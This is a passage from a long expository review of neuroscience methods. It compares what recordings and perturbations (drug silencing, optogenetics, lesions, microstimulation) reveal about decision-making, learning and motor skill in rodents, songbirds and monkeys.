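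If a neuron switches abruptly whenever the other side takes the lead, but at a different time on each trial, its average firing across trials will seem to change gradually. Hanks and his co-workers therefore used a model of the rats' behaviour to estimate the accumulated evidence at each moment, and compared the neurons' firing with that estimate. PPC firing changed smoothly with the size of the lead, whereas FOF firing changed much more sharply around zero, where the lead passes from one side to the other, so it mostly signalled which side was ahead.

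This made PPC look like the better candidate for accumulating the evidence. But in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) injected muscimol into the two areas in 14 rats and found that performance on the clicks task depended much more on FOF.

| Test | FOF silenced | PPC silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, one hemisphere silenced | 52% bias towards the silenced side | 4.2% bias, not significant |
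| Clicks, both hemispheres silenced | Performance fell by 10.3% | Performance fell by 3.6% |
| Free choice, one hemisphere silenced | Significant bias towards the silenced side | 26% bias towards the silenced side |
| One port lit, one hemisphere silenced | No significant effect | No significant effect at ordinary doses |

On free-choice trials, there were no clicks, both side ports lit up, and the rat got water from either one. These trials were randomly mixed with the clicks trials, so both kinds were tested under the same injection into PPC. The injection biased the rats' choices on free-choice trials but not on clicks trials. The free-choice bias is good evidence that the drug was working. Katz's group used a free-choice task in the same way to check that they had silenced LIP.

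Erlich's group also checked whether they had missed a role for PPC in the clicks task. Doses as high as 2,500 nanograms produced no bias. Silencing both hemispheres had no more effect than silencing one, which is evidence against the intact side taking over. In the first group of rats, a small bias had come mainly from the first injection, but a second group did not show this effect. In a third group, the researchers injected slightly further back, in case they had misjudged where PPC lies, and again found no bias. The null result is therefore stronger than the one in LIP, where a bias appeared once researchers silenced more tissue and looked at the earliest trials.

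PPC may still have some influence on these choices. When Erlich and colleagues silenced FOF in both hemispheres, also silencing PPC in one hemisphere produced a 15.1% bias. They suggest that PPC provides a weak signal that FOF normally overrides. Their conclusion applies only to sounds. They cite an experiment by Raposo and colleagues in which silencing rat PPC impaired a visual version of a similar task but not an auditory one. But rat PPC is only about 0.75 millimetres from front to back, so the drug could easily have spread to the visual areas behind it. That could explain some of the visual impairment and perhaps part of the free-choice bias, since lights marked the ports.

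### When the frontal area matters

To find out what FOF contributes, Erlich's group fitted a model of the decision to the rats' choices. In simplified form, the accumulated evidence, a, changes as

da/dt = λa + (right clicks) − (left clicks) + noise

If λ is negative, the total leaks away and early clicks lose their influence. In normal sessions λ was about 1.2 per second, so early clicks counted slightly more than late ones. With FOF silenced in both hemispheres, λ was about −4.1 per second. At that rate, a click half a second before the end of the stimulus keeps about 13% of its weight.

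One explanation is that FOF stores the accumulated evidence. Another is that FOF passes it on to the areas that produce the movement, while routes bypassing FOF carry only recent evidence. Silencing one hemisphere helped to separate these possibilities. It biased the rats towards one side, and when the other side was correct, they performed at chance on even the easiest trials. If silencing had only shifted the accumulated total, the rats should still have answered those trials correctly, because the correct side had a large lead. In the best-fitting model, silencing reversed about 52% of decisions towards the correct side after they were made, however strong the evidence. Erlich and colleagues concluded that FOF probably belongs to the output stage.

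Hanks and colleagues tested this by silencing FOF in one hemisphere with light. Silencing it during the second half of a one-second stimulus biased choices by 10.6%, about as much as silencing it for the whole trial. Silencing it during the first half had no significant effect. In other rats, silencing FOF during the last 250 milliseconds of the clicks biased choices by 5.4%, but silencing it during the preceding 250 milliseconds had no significant effect.

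The method can detect an earlier contribution. In a similar experiment on the anterior dorsal striatum, part of the basal ganglia, *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that silencing during the first half of the stimulus had a significant effect, larger than the effect in FOF. That makes FOF's late role more convincing. But because only one hemisphere was silenced, the missing early effect in FOF could have another explanation, which experiments on mouse premotor cortex illustrate.

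### A parietal signal about earlier trials

If rats hardly need PPC to compare clicks, its activity may serve another purpose. Erlich's group suggested that it could help rats judge how confident to be. Work on another task suggests that PPC may play a role in how past trials influence rats.

Athena Akrami and colleagues studied rats that had to compare the loudness of two sounds separated by a delay. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Prior Experience Influences Working Memory* (2018), PPC firing during the delay depended much more on the loudness of sounds from previous trials than on the sound the rat had just heard. The researchers had expected PPC to hold the first sound in memory.

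Past sounds affect these judgements through contraction bias, in which the memory of the first sound shifts towards sounds heard earlier. After a run of quiet sounds, for example, a rat tends to remember the next one as quieter than it was. *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory* describes how silencing PPC greatly reduced this bias but left biases unrelated to the sounds unchanged. PPC activity therefore affected the rat's choices through the influence of earlier sounds. An experiment that tested only whether silencing damaged the memory of the current sound could have missed this role.

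The timing of silencing matters for the same reason. Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2017), in *History-based action selection bias in posterior parietal cortex*, found mouse PPC neurons whose activity between trials reflected earlier choices and their outcomes. Silencing PPC between trials made the mice's choices depend less on this history, but silencing it during trials did not. An experiment that began silencing at the start of each trial would have missed this effect.

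The form this history takes is less clear. *Mesoscale functional architecture in medial posterior parietal cortex* reports that a mouse's tail was still away from its usual angle several seconds after a response. Neurons that seem to store the last choice, especially those in the neighbouring part of somatosensory cortex that represents the trunk, might therefore be signalling the animal's posture. Silencing cannot easily rule this out, because if a mouse uses its posture as a reminder, silencing neurons that sense posture could also reduce the influence of past choices. Filming the body during the recordings would help to distinguish memory from posture.

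### Movement signals across mouse cortex

So far the comparison has involved a few areas that researchers chose because they expected them to matter. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) instead compared recording and silencing across the whole upper surface of mouse cortex.

Their mice saw striped patterns on screens to the left and right, and turned a wheel to bring the higher-contrast one to the centre. If no pattern appeared, they had to hold the wheel still, so the task separates the decision to move from the choice of direction. The researchers measured activity with widefield calcium imaging, in which neurons fluoresce when active and a camera records the whole surface at once. They also used recordings from individual neurons in the same task.

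Information about the pattern appeared mainly in visual cortex and secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Shortly before a movement, the researchers could tell from most of the imaged areas whether the mouse was about to turn the wheel. These signals were strongest in primary motor and somatosensory cortex. But the researchers couldn't tell from the images which way the mouse would turn. Individual neurons that predicted the direction were rare, making up 2.3% of those in secondary motor cortex.

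They then used a laser to silence one of 52 sites on randomly chosen trials. When the patterns on the two sides had equal contrast, silencing visual cortex reduced choices of the pattern on the opposite side by 35 percentage points, and silencing secondary motor cortex reduced them by 22. Silencing other sites produced no clear bias. Across the cortex, the size of the bias correlated closely with how well the researchers could decode the pattern from each site.

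Movement signals, by contrast, did not predict which areas the mice needed to turn the wheel. Silencing primary motor or somatosensory cortex did not make the mice less likely to turn it, even with a stronger laser. Silencing primary motor cortex did reduce the wheel's peak speed by 21%. The activity there may help control the details of the movement. It may also be a copy of a command from other areas, or reflect movements unrelated to the task, such as fidgeting.

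Zatka-Haas and his co-workers used 25-millisecond laser pulses to find out when the two important areas contributed. Pulses to visual cortex impaired performance until about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and pulses to secondary motor cortex did so until about 174 milliseconds. These times matched the times when the researchers could best decode the pattern from each area. The mice typically began to turn the wheel about 100 milliseconds later.

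The group also tested whether recordings could predict the effects of silencing. They modelled the evidence for a left choice as

Z_L = α_L + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L

V and M are the activity of visual and secondary motor cortex in the right (R) or left (L) hemisphere, α_L is a constant, and the other terms are weights. A matching equation gives Z_R, the evidence for a right choice. The probability of each choice divided by the probability of holding still is e raised to the power of the evidence for that choice.

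The researchers fitted the model's weights to the imaging data without using any silencing trials, then simulated silencing by setting one area's activity to zero. In visual cortex, the weights for the two hemispheres had opposite signs, so activity on one side made turns in one direction more likely and turns in the other less likely. In secondary motor cortex, both weights were positive. The model therefore predicted that silencing visual cortex would cause more turns in the wrong direction, while silencing secondary motor cortex would mainly cause the mouse to miss the pattern. Another silencing experiment produced a similar pattern of errors.

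This is a strong result, because a decoder's weights are often weak evidence of what the brain uses. But the researchers already knew from the earlier silencing which two areas to include and when to measure them. Without that information, the same recordings might have produced a model that relied on the widespread movement signals.

The null result in primary motor cortex is less conclusive. The laser silenced one spot in one hemisphere, but the mouse turned the wheel with its forepaws, so motor cortex in the other hemisphere might have been enough to start the movement. Zatka-Haas and colleagues accept that other areas may have compensated, or that many areas may produce the movement together, so that silencing one makes little difference.

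### Choice signals across the whole brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups using the same mouse task, has since extended the recordings far below the cortical surface. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The electrodes covered 279 brain areas, and the researchers isolated 75,708 single neurons.

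The mice again turned a wheel to bring a pattern to the centre of a screen, but this time it appeared on only one side. It appeared on the left in 80% of trials during some blocks and on the right in 80% during others, which made the side more predictable. In many brain areas, the researchers could decode the choice from activity in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel first moved. Some of the strongest signals came from the hindbrain, midbrain and thalamus, but the researchers could also decode the choice from motor, somatosensory and even visual cortex.

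This seems to contradict Zatka-Haas and colleagues, who found hardly any signals about the direction of choice in the cortex. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each analysis held constant. Zatka-Haas and colleagues compared left and right choices made in response to the same stimuli. The brain-wide decoder did not separate the choice from the stimulus or the block. The mice answered correctly on 81% of trials, so their choices usually matched the stimulus, and much of the decoder's success could have come from the stimulus.

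Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also tested neurons one at a time while holding the other variables constant. In this test, fewer areas and only 0.5% of all neurons had a significant signal for the stimulus. The decoding results still show what another brain area could learn from the activity, including through its correlation with something else.

Impending movement is another possible source. Meshulam's group found activity related to it almost everywhere in the brain, and other parts of the body may already be moving just before the wheel does. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, used video of mice to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons. Movement signals differed between areas and were stronger in those closer to the muscles, so researchers cannot simply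 subtract them as a uniform background.

The brain-wide map is most useful for deciding where to silence next, particularly below the cortex, where Zatka-Haas and colleagues suspect that mice select the action. It cannot show how many of the areas with a choice signal influence the choice. Silencing them one at a time might not show this either, because several areas may hold the same information.

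### Two hemispheres that hold the same plan

The clearest evidence for this kind of redundancy comes from mouse premotor cortex. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues used light to silence it while mice were planning a movement. When they silenced one hemisphere, activity related to the plan disappeared there but returned soon after the light went off. It did not return when they silenced both hemispheres.

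The comparison suggests that the recovered plan must have come from the intact hemisphere. The silenced neurons could not have kept it, since their activity had been interrupted. If a third area had kept a copy and could restore it, the plan should also have returned after silencing both sides, but it did not. When Li and his co-workers cut the corpus callosum, the fibres that connect the hemispheres, each side could still maintain a plan by itself. The hemispheres can thus store the plan separately, and the connection between them allows one to restore it in the other.

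Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, followed this up by recording from both hemispheres at once. Mice used their whiskers to feel whether a pole was forward or backward, waited 1.7 seconds, then licked left or right to report its position. About 42% of the neurons in each hemisphere fired differently in the two kinds of trial, and the researchers could predict the lick from activity in either one. Silencing one hemisphere early in the wait reduced correct answers only from 83.9% to 77.3%. On its own, this result would suggest that premotor cortex contributed little.

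But the average hid large differences between mice. In some, each hemisphere kept its signal while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also eliminated the signal on the right, and neither side recovered well. Mice recovered their performance best when the unsilenced hemisphere could keep its signal. The pole was usually on the right, so its touch signals went mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere drove the left instead.

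Decoding the same choice from two places is therefore weak evidence of redundancy, because one signal may depend entirely on the other. In normal trials, the two hemispheres agreed closely in both kinds of mice, though somewhat less closely in those whose hemispheres could work independently. Silencing one side while recording from the other distinguished the two kinds much more directly.

Redundancy also complicates the timing experiment in rats, because Hanks and his co-workers silenced FOF in only one hemisphere. If the rat's hemispheres support each other in the same way, FOF could have recovered from early silencing before the rat had to respond, but would have had no time to recover from late silencing. FOF could then have had an early role even though early silencing had no effect. FOF's sharp, all-or-nothing responses and the model of the rats' errors still favour a role at the end,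 but briefly silencing both sides early in the clicks would be a better test.

### Value signals that update expectations

In most of these experiments, researchers compared choices on silenced trials with choices on normal trials. That comparison can miss a signal the animal uses to learn, because its effects appear on later trials. This matters especially for value, the amount of reward an animal expects, because an animal can use value both to choose between options and to learn from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got.

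The two uses are hard to separate when an animal chooses an option and then learns about that same option. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used a two-step task. A rat first chose between two ports. Each choice usually opened one of two outcome ports, but opened the other 20% of the time. The rat then had to enter the open port. At any time, one outcome port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities switched without warning.

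To perform well, the rat must learn the value of each outcome port, V, and use it to calculate the value of each first choice, Q. Suppose it values the outcome ports at 0.8 and 0.2. The choice that leads to the better port 80% of the time is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other choice is worth 0.32. The rats' behaviour fitted this strategy well. They used Q to choose and V to learn, so the researchers could look for each separately in the brain.

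They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area known for signals about value. After accounting for related variables such as the choice and the reward, they found that 36% of 477 recorded units (single neurons or small groups) signalled the value of the outcome port. Only 7% signalled the difference in value between the two choices. Silencing the area while the rat was at the outcome port made its next choice less consistent with planning. Silencing it from then until the next choice had no significant effect.

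Timing alone would not settle the matter, because a rat could already be planning its next choice while drinking. Miller and his co-workers therefore used a model to work out what each kind of damage would look like. In the model, the rat updates the value of the port it has just visited as

new V = α_value × old V + α_reward × R + (1 − α_value − α_reward) × E[V]

R is the reward it has just received, and E[V] is the average reward from choosing at random. The old value summarises earlier rewards, so reducing α_value weakens their influence but leaves the latest reward's influence intact. Reducing α_reward does the opposite. Disrupting the choice itself would weaken the influence of all past rewards.

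In the rats, silencing reduced the influence of rewards from the two previous trials, but not of the reward they had just received. This matches a loss of the old value. Orbitofrontal cortex most likely supplies the expected reward to another area, which updates it. Because the prediction is specific, this result is more persuasive than a simple failure to affect choice, although it depends on the model describing the rats' strategy well.

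Other researchers think the area does drive choices. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes the theory that the area's neurons represent the values of the options on offer, and that these signals are enough to generate a decision. Miller and colleagues discuss experiments in mice and monkeys in which disrupting the area on some trials changed the choices on those trials. Those animals chose between different amounts of differently flavoured rewards, whereas Miller's rats always worked for water.

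Flavour probably does not explain the whole disagreement, because other recent work found that silencing orbitofrontal cortex had no effect on the choices of rats choosing between flavours. Species may differ, or the area may help to revise an animal's strategy whenever new information arrives. That would happen after a reward in Miller's task, but just before the choice when an animal sees a new pair of offers. The evidence so far for a role in learning is good in rats, but it doesn't rule out a role in choices generally.

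### Learning a cue and acting on it

Reinhold, Iadarola and colleagues (2025), in *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, separated learning from later performance more directly. They used a flash of light to activate neurons running from visual cortex to a part of the striatum near its tail, and taught mice to reach for a food pellet in response to this activation. The mice could not sense the pellet arriving, so they had to learn that the activation meant food was available.

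The researchers measured learning with d′, which here compares how often the mice reached just after the cue and just before it. A value near zero means the cue made no difference. In well-trained mice, silencing this part of the striatum on randomly chosen trials had no effect on their response to the cue, even though it removed more than 85% of the activity of the area's output neurons. On this test alone, the area would have seemed irrelevant to the task.

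Silencing it at every cue during 20 days of training, however, limited the rise in d′ to 0.12, compared with 0.77 in control mice. Once the silencing stopped, the mice began to learn, and their d′ had risen by 0.54 by day 40, so the earlier silencing had not permanently damaged their ability to learn. During silencing, they could still make the reaches normally but failed to learn from them.

Recordings helped to explain why. Neurons in this part of the striatum signalled whether the mouse had reached, whether it had obtained food and whether the reach had followed a cue. This combination predicted how the mouse's behaviour would change on the next trial. By contrast, injecting muscimol into the superior colliculus of trained mice disrupted cued reaches but not spontaneous ones. The learned response therefore seems to depend on a route through the colliculus that doesn't require this part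 of the striatum.

Reinhold's group acknowledges that the little striatal activity left after silencing might have been enough for trained mice to respond. But the same silencing severely impaired learning, so the remaining activity would have to be enough for responding but not for learning. The result also applies to only one part of the striatum. In the clicks task, silencing a part further forward changed the choice on the same trial.

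## When the perturbation gives the misleading answer

In most of the conflicts so far, silencing an area seemed to show that a signal decoded from it was unimportant. Perturbations can also make an area look more important than it is. Suddenly silencing an area can disturb other parts of the brain and so ruin a behaviour that the animal can perform well without that area. Stimulation can activate neurons far from the electrode, or produce activity that never occurs naturally. It can also make an area that matters look unimportant, by changing the area's activity greatly while leaving behaviour almost untouched.

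### A skill that survives a lesion but not a drug

Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard trains rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat settles on its own precise sequence of movements to fill the interval. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, destroyed motor cortex in rats that had already learned the task. On the first day of testing after the lesion, the rats made the same movements as before. Rats that lost motor cortex before training could not learn such sequences (this comparison used 15 intact rats and 11 with lesions; Olveczky, 2015). Kawai and colleagues concluded that motor cortex "tutors" circuits below the cortex, which can then perform the skill alone.

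The laboratory discovered by accident that temporarily silencing motor cortex can affect behaviour differently from destroying part of it, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. When the researchers silenced rats' motor cortex with muscimol, the rats could no longer do the task. During one injection they damaged a rat's motor cortex, so they destroyed that part of it completely. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, without having practised since.

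In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected 100 nanolitres of muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats, on the side opposite the preferred paw. The rats' paw movements became disordered, and far fewer of their presses came within 20% of the target interval. Even the rat that received the weakest solution, at 1/25 of the usual concentration, had clear deficits. Two rats that received larger volumes made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

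Wider spread probably does not explain why the drug did more harm than the lesions. In earlier studies, larger doses of muscimol affected roughly 4 to 14 cubic millimetres, whereas the laboratory's lesions exceeded 23. Activating motor cortex also disrupted the task. In five other rats, Otchy's group stimulated it with light for 50 milliseconds or one second, starting at the first press. The same light caused no visible movement in resting rats.

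Otchy and colleagues propose that a sudden change in input from motor cortex disrupts the lower circuits that produce the skill, and that these circuits adjust within days if the input remains absent. This is plausible, but they did not record from those circuits in the rats. Later work from the same laboratory, *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022), supports the general picture. When the researchers silenced only the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum, they found that rats needed this pathway to learn the skill but not to perform it. Silencing the thalamic neurons that project to the striatum disrupted the learned skill and stopped the rats from relearning it, which is hard to explain as a temporary effect of losing the input.

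### Following the disruption into the song circuit

Otchy's group used zebra finches to see what happens downstream, because researchers know the circuits for the birds' courtship song well. A cluster of neurons called HVC controls the timing of the song and receives excitatory input from another cluster, the nucleus interface (Nif).

The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In five other birds, they silenced Nif on both sides with muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into variable, unstructured sounds, like those of a young bird starting to learn or an adult without HVC. The same dose injected 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

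An earlier attempt to silence Nif in adult birds found no obvious effect on song. Otchy and colleagues doubt that result, partly because it is unclear how much drug the birds received. All of their own injections into Nif severely disrupted song.

The lesioned birds had not sung on the first day, so they might have had the same problem and recovered before they sang again. The researchers therefore recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif in one hemisphere with an electric current. Of the 11 birds they tested, only four lost more than 80% of Nif, and most of the results come from those four. Spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply at once, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours (the time taken to regain about 63% of the loss). The birds started singing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were reliably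 back to normal. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern no more than normal drift in the recordings would produce.

HVC's activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, with correlations of about −0.9. This is good evidence that the loss of Nif, rather than the current itself, caused the disruption, but it does not show that Nif supplied any part of the song. Varying the size of a perturbation therefore cannot by itself show whether a region's role is instructive or permissive.

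Otchy and his co-workers also simulated HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons, in which each group excites the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity travelled slowly along the chain and often died out. The chain recovered when the model neurons adjusted their excitability to restore their usual firing rates, a process called homeostatic regulation. The simulation predicted that songs after a lesion would be slower and stop early more often. Both changes appeared in the birds and then faded. This supports the explanation, though the researchers accept that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

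They conclude that Nif is permissive for adult song. HVC relies on drive from Nif but can produce the song without information from it. Nif may be instructive in other behaviour, since it gives HVC the auditory signals that young birds need to learn a song by imitation. Without the lesions and the recordings from HVC, the muscimol experiment would have suggested that Nif helps generate the song.

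### When recovery hides a real role

Lesions can also make an area look less important than it was. *Methods matter* describes how monkeys that lose either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus have only temporary trouble making saccades, while monkeys that lose both have lasting deficits. Recovery after one lesion therefore doesn't show that the missing area had no part in the behaviour.

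Otchy's group answers this objection by noting that their animals recovered without practising. The rats also returned to their own peculiar movements, and the birds to their own songs, which would be unlikely if they had relearned the skills with different circuits. The argument is convincing for these two skills, but it doesn't apply to every case of recovery.

In 2018, Hong and colleagues studied mice that used their whiskers to detect an object. Optogenetic silencing and lesions of barrel cortex, the area that receives signals from the whiskers, both impaired detection at first, but the lesioned mice had fully recovered by the next session. They recovered sooner if they returned to the task early. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, point out two possible explanations: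 barrel cortex may normally perform the detection and another area may quickly replace it, or its sudden loss may briefly disrupt the area that normally performs the detection. Mice that lost barrel cortex before training still learned the task, so other areas can support detection, but this doesn't establish which area an intact mouse uses.

Whether mice need barrel cortex also depends on the task. Ryan, Laughton and colleagues (2022), in *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, trained mice to use a single whisker and then destroyed about one or two barrels, or around 10,000 neurons, with a laser. Mice that had to judge whether a pole was near or far did worse for several days, while mice that only had to detect the pole showed a small, brief decline. Mice that were failing the location task could detect the pole with high accuracy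 as soon as they were switched to the detection task, so they could still feel it. Ryan and colleagues call the loss permanent, which a few days of testing can't establish, but it clearly lasted beyond the point at which the mice in Hong's group's study recovered.

Researchers have had a similar argument about motor cortex. Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, found that silencing cortex with light stopped mice from starting or completing a reach for a food pellet. They suggest that their result differs from Kawai's because the mice had to aim a paw at an exact place, while the rats mainly had to time their lever presses. One of Kawai's rats had moved to the lever with unusual precision, and it did get worse after its lesion. But Guo's group also silenced cortex suddenly, so their result could include the kind of side effect that Otchy's group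 described.

Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, avoided this problem by using lesions throughout. Their rats pressed three levers in a set order. Six rats practised one sequence until it was automatic. After losing motor cortex on both sides, all but one returned to their earlier performance within a few days. Seven other rats had to follow lights that signalled a changing sequence, or repeat that sequence from memory. After the same lesions, their success rate fell to about chance (8.3%) and had not returned to its earlier level after another month of training, though they could still press single levers without difficulty.

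Rats that practised an automatic sequence alongside the flexible task came to need motor cortex for the automatic sequence too. Kawai's finding therefore applies to a skill that rats practise in isolation, and is weak evidence about the role of motor cortex in movement generally.

### Sudden and lasting loss in the same animal

Besides lasting longer than a brief silencing, a lesion can kill connected neurons elsewhere, and the surgery interrupts training. Quintana's group removed primary visual cortex (V1) from seven mice trained to detect faint patterns. The mice were impaired at first and recovered substantially within a week, but not completely. They had also lost many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus, which might explain the remaining deficit.

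The group therefore used light to imitate both kinds of loss in the same 13 mice. They first silenced V1 on a third of the trials, and the mice needed much higher contrast to detect the pattern on those trials. They then kept the light on for whole sessions, about 57 minutes a day, for six days. On the first full day, the mice's threshold no longer differed significantly from normal. Finally, they went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, and the impairment returned on the first full day.

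The deficit returned with brief silencing, which suggests that mice normally rely on V1 and can switch to another source when it is unavailable. If V1 had been merely permissive, another area should have adjusted to its absence, and brief silencing should then have done little harm. The deficit could also have returned because a homeostatic adjustment wore off between sessions, when V1 was active again, but then the mice should have started each day of continuous silencing badly and improved, and they did not.

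This is reasonable evidence for an instructive role. The evidence that another area took over is weaker, because the continuous light reduced recorded V1 activity by only 76%. The mice could have learned to respond to a weaker V1 signal, which would be easier when it was equally weak on every trial. Slonina and colleagues mention the argument that recovery from a permanent lesion is characteristic of a permissive area. The V1 results are a good reason not to classify an area as permissive from recovery alone.

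| Area and behaviour | After sudden silencing | After lasting loss | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat motor cortex, timed lever presses | Severe impairment | No loss of skill at the first test, 5 to 10 days later | Lower circuits adjust to the missing input |
| Finch Nif, courtship song | Song breaks down | Normal song within two days | HVC regains its normal activity |
| Mouse barrel cortex, detecting an object | Impairment | Full recovery by the next session, helped by practice | Relearning, or recovery of another area |
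| Mouse V1, detecting a faint pattern | Severe impairment | Substantial recovery within days | Mice use another area, or what remains of V1 activity |

No fixed waiting time suits every brain area. Quintana and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice recovered their ability to tell tones apart within hours of losing auditory cortex, but did not recover during optogenetic silencing that lasted about as long. Lesions may therefore trigger forms of compensation that silencing does not. By contrast, *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* reports that permanently silencing the inhibitory neurons in HVC ruined finches' songs for about two months, after which the songs rapidly improved.

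Recording throughout recovery is more informative than testing on a single day. *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* (2024) describes a way to make small lesions without physically disturbing the recording electrodes, so researchers can compare the surrounding tissue before the lesion, just after it and weeks later.

### How far a perturbation spreads

Silencing can also mislead by affecting tissue outside the target area. Ryan and colleagues note that optogenetic silencing can affect neurons more than a millimetre away, even when the light covers a much smaller area. Experimenters can check for this by silencing neighbouring areas. In *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* (2026), silencing barrel cortex during a whisker stimulus made mice 38% less likely to lick, while silencing the forepaw region about a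 millimetre away had no significant effect. Spread between those two areas is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in licking, but the result does not rule out disruption that travels along neural connections.

Electrical stimulation is harder to confine. A current excites axons as well as cell bodies, and many of the axons near an electrode are only passing through from neurons elsewhere. When the current starts a spike partway along an axon, the spike travels forward to the axon's usual targets and also backward to the cell body (antidromic activation). From the cell body, it can spread into the neuron's other branches and reach areas with no direct connection to the stimulated site.

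In 2009, Histed, Bonin and Reid imaged neurons in mice and cats during microstimulation. Even weak currents activated sparse, scattered neurons, some millimetres away, probably through axons very close to the electrode tip. This conflicts with the simpler assumption behind the MT experiments that the current directly excites only a small ball of tissue. The MT effects remain convincing because they depended so closely on the electrode's position, but they don't show which neurons were responsible.

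The same uncertainty applies when stimulating motor cortex produces complex movements. Guo and colleagues point out that the current might be acting on the neurons there or travelling backward along incoming axons (antidromically) to the areas that send them input. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity based on spontaneous circuit dynamics* (2024) lists another route, in which the stimulated neurons excite others through their ordinary connections. To address the problem, it proposes estimating from resting activity how neural clusters influence one another, then using those estimates to predict where stimulation will spread before testing its effect on behaviour.

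Silencing some neurons can also activate others. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues in mice that had learned to associate a place with cocaine. The researchers inhibited the 6% of neurons in one part of the hippocampus that had been active when the mice were in that place, and a different, previously quiet group became active. The mice lost their preference for the place. The new activity helped replace the old association, so the behavioural change did not come only from removing the original signal.

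### Activity patterns the brain never makes

Even a perturbation confined to its target can produce an unnatural result. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) begin by arguing that researchers can draw causal conclusions only about a variable that they set independently of everything else. Suppose researchers randomly activate the neurons that run from area A to area B, and behaviour changes. This shows that those neurons affect both B and behaviour. The link between B and behaviour is still a correlation, because the neurons might have affected behaviour by another route.

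A causal effect can also fail to show what the perturbed part does. If removing a transistor from a radio makes the sound noisier, that doesn't mean the transistor's job is to reduce noise. Similarly, if disturbing the basal ganglia changes the speed of a movement, the basal ganglia don't necessarily control speed.

Jazayeri and Afraz's main argument concerns patterns of activity. The activity of a group of neurons can be plotted on a graph with one axis for each neuron's firing rate, so that each point represents one possible state of the group. The neurons' inputs and connections confine them to a small part of this space during a given task, which Jazayeri and Afraz call the intrinsic manifold. If two neurons always fire at the same rate, for example, their manifold is a diagonal line. Raising both rates by 10 spikes per second keeps the pair on the line, but raising only one moves it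 off the line and into a state that later stages never normally receive.

They compare the problem to studying a clock. Moving its atoms independently and at random would reveal little about how it works. Turning a whole cogwheel, which moves its atoms together without changing their relative positions, would reveal more. The equivalent for neurons is to push activity along patterns that occur naturally.

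This seems contradictory, because an experimenter who respects the natural correlations doesn't seem to be setting anything independently. Jazayeri and Afraz reply that turning one cogwheel preserves its shape but breaks its usual relation to the others. They accept that every perturbation is therefore unnatural at some scale. For example, if a third neuron normally rises whenever two others do, raising only those two is natural for the pair but unnatural for all three. Muscimol in Nif is a clear case, because it forces HVC to operate without an input it normally has.

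So the advice is to keep a perturbation as natural as possible for the neurons under study, and to measure its effects on other neurons. Most current tools do this poorly. According to *Spatiotemporally precise optogenetic activation of sensory neurons in freely walking Drosophila* (2020), brief optogenetic pulses generally do not recreate the activity patterns of natural behaviour. Steering a language model similarly risks pushing its activations into states that ordinary inputs never produce.

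Unnatural stimulation can still be useful where neighbouring neurons have similar preferences, as in MT, but it is less informative where their preferences differ, as they do for real self-motion in MSTd.

### Large changes with little effect

A perturbation can also fail because it changes activity in ways that later stages do not read. Suppose that the drive to a muscle, m, depends on two neurons in motor cortex:

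m = n₁ + n₂

Raising n₁ by 10 and lowering n₂ by 10 changes the activity a lot but does not change m. Raising each by 1 is a much smaller change, but it increases m by 2. With many neurons and muscles, the equation becomes **m** = W**n**, where **n** lists the firing rates and W contains the readout weights. Any change **d** for which W**d** = 0 has no effect on the muscles. Researchers call such directions output-null, and those that do affect the muscles output-potent.

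Kaufman and colleagues used this idea in 2014 to explain how motor cortex can be very active while a monkey plans a reach but keeps still. They found that activity during planning lay mostly in output-null directions and moved into output-potent ones when the reach began. A decoder could predict the coming reach from the planning activity, although that activity was not yet driving the arm. The planning activity was probably still useful, because it could prepare the circuit for the right movement. "Null" therefore describes one readout at one time, and other areas may read the same activity.

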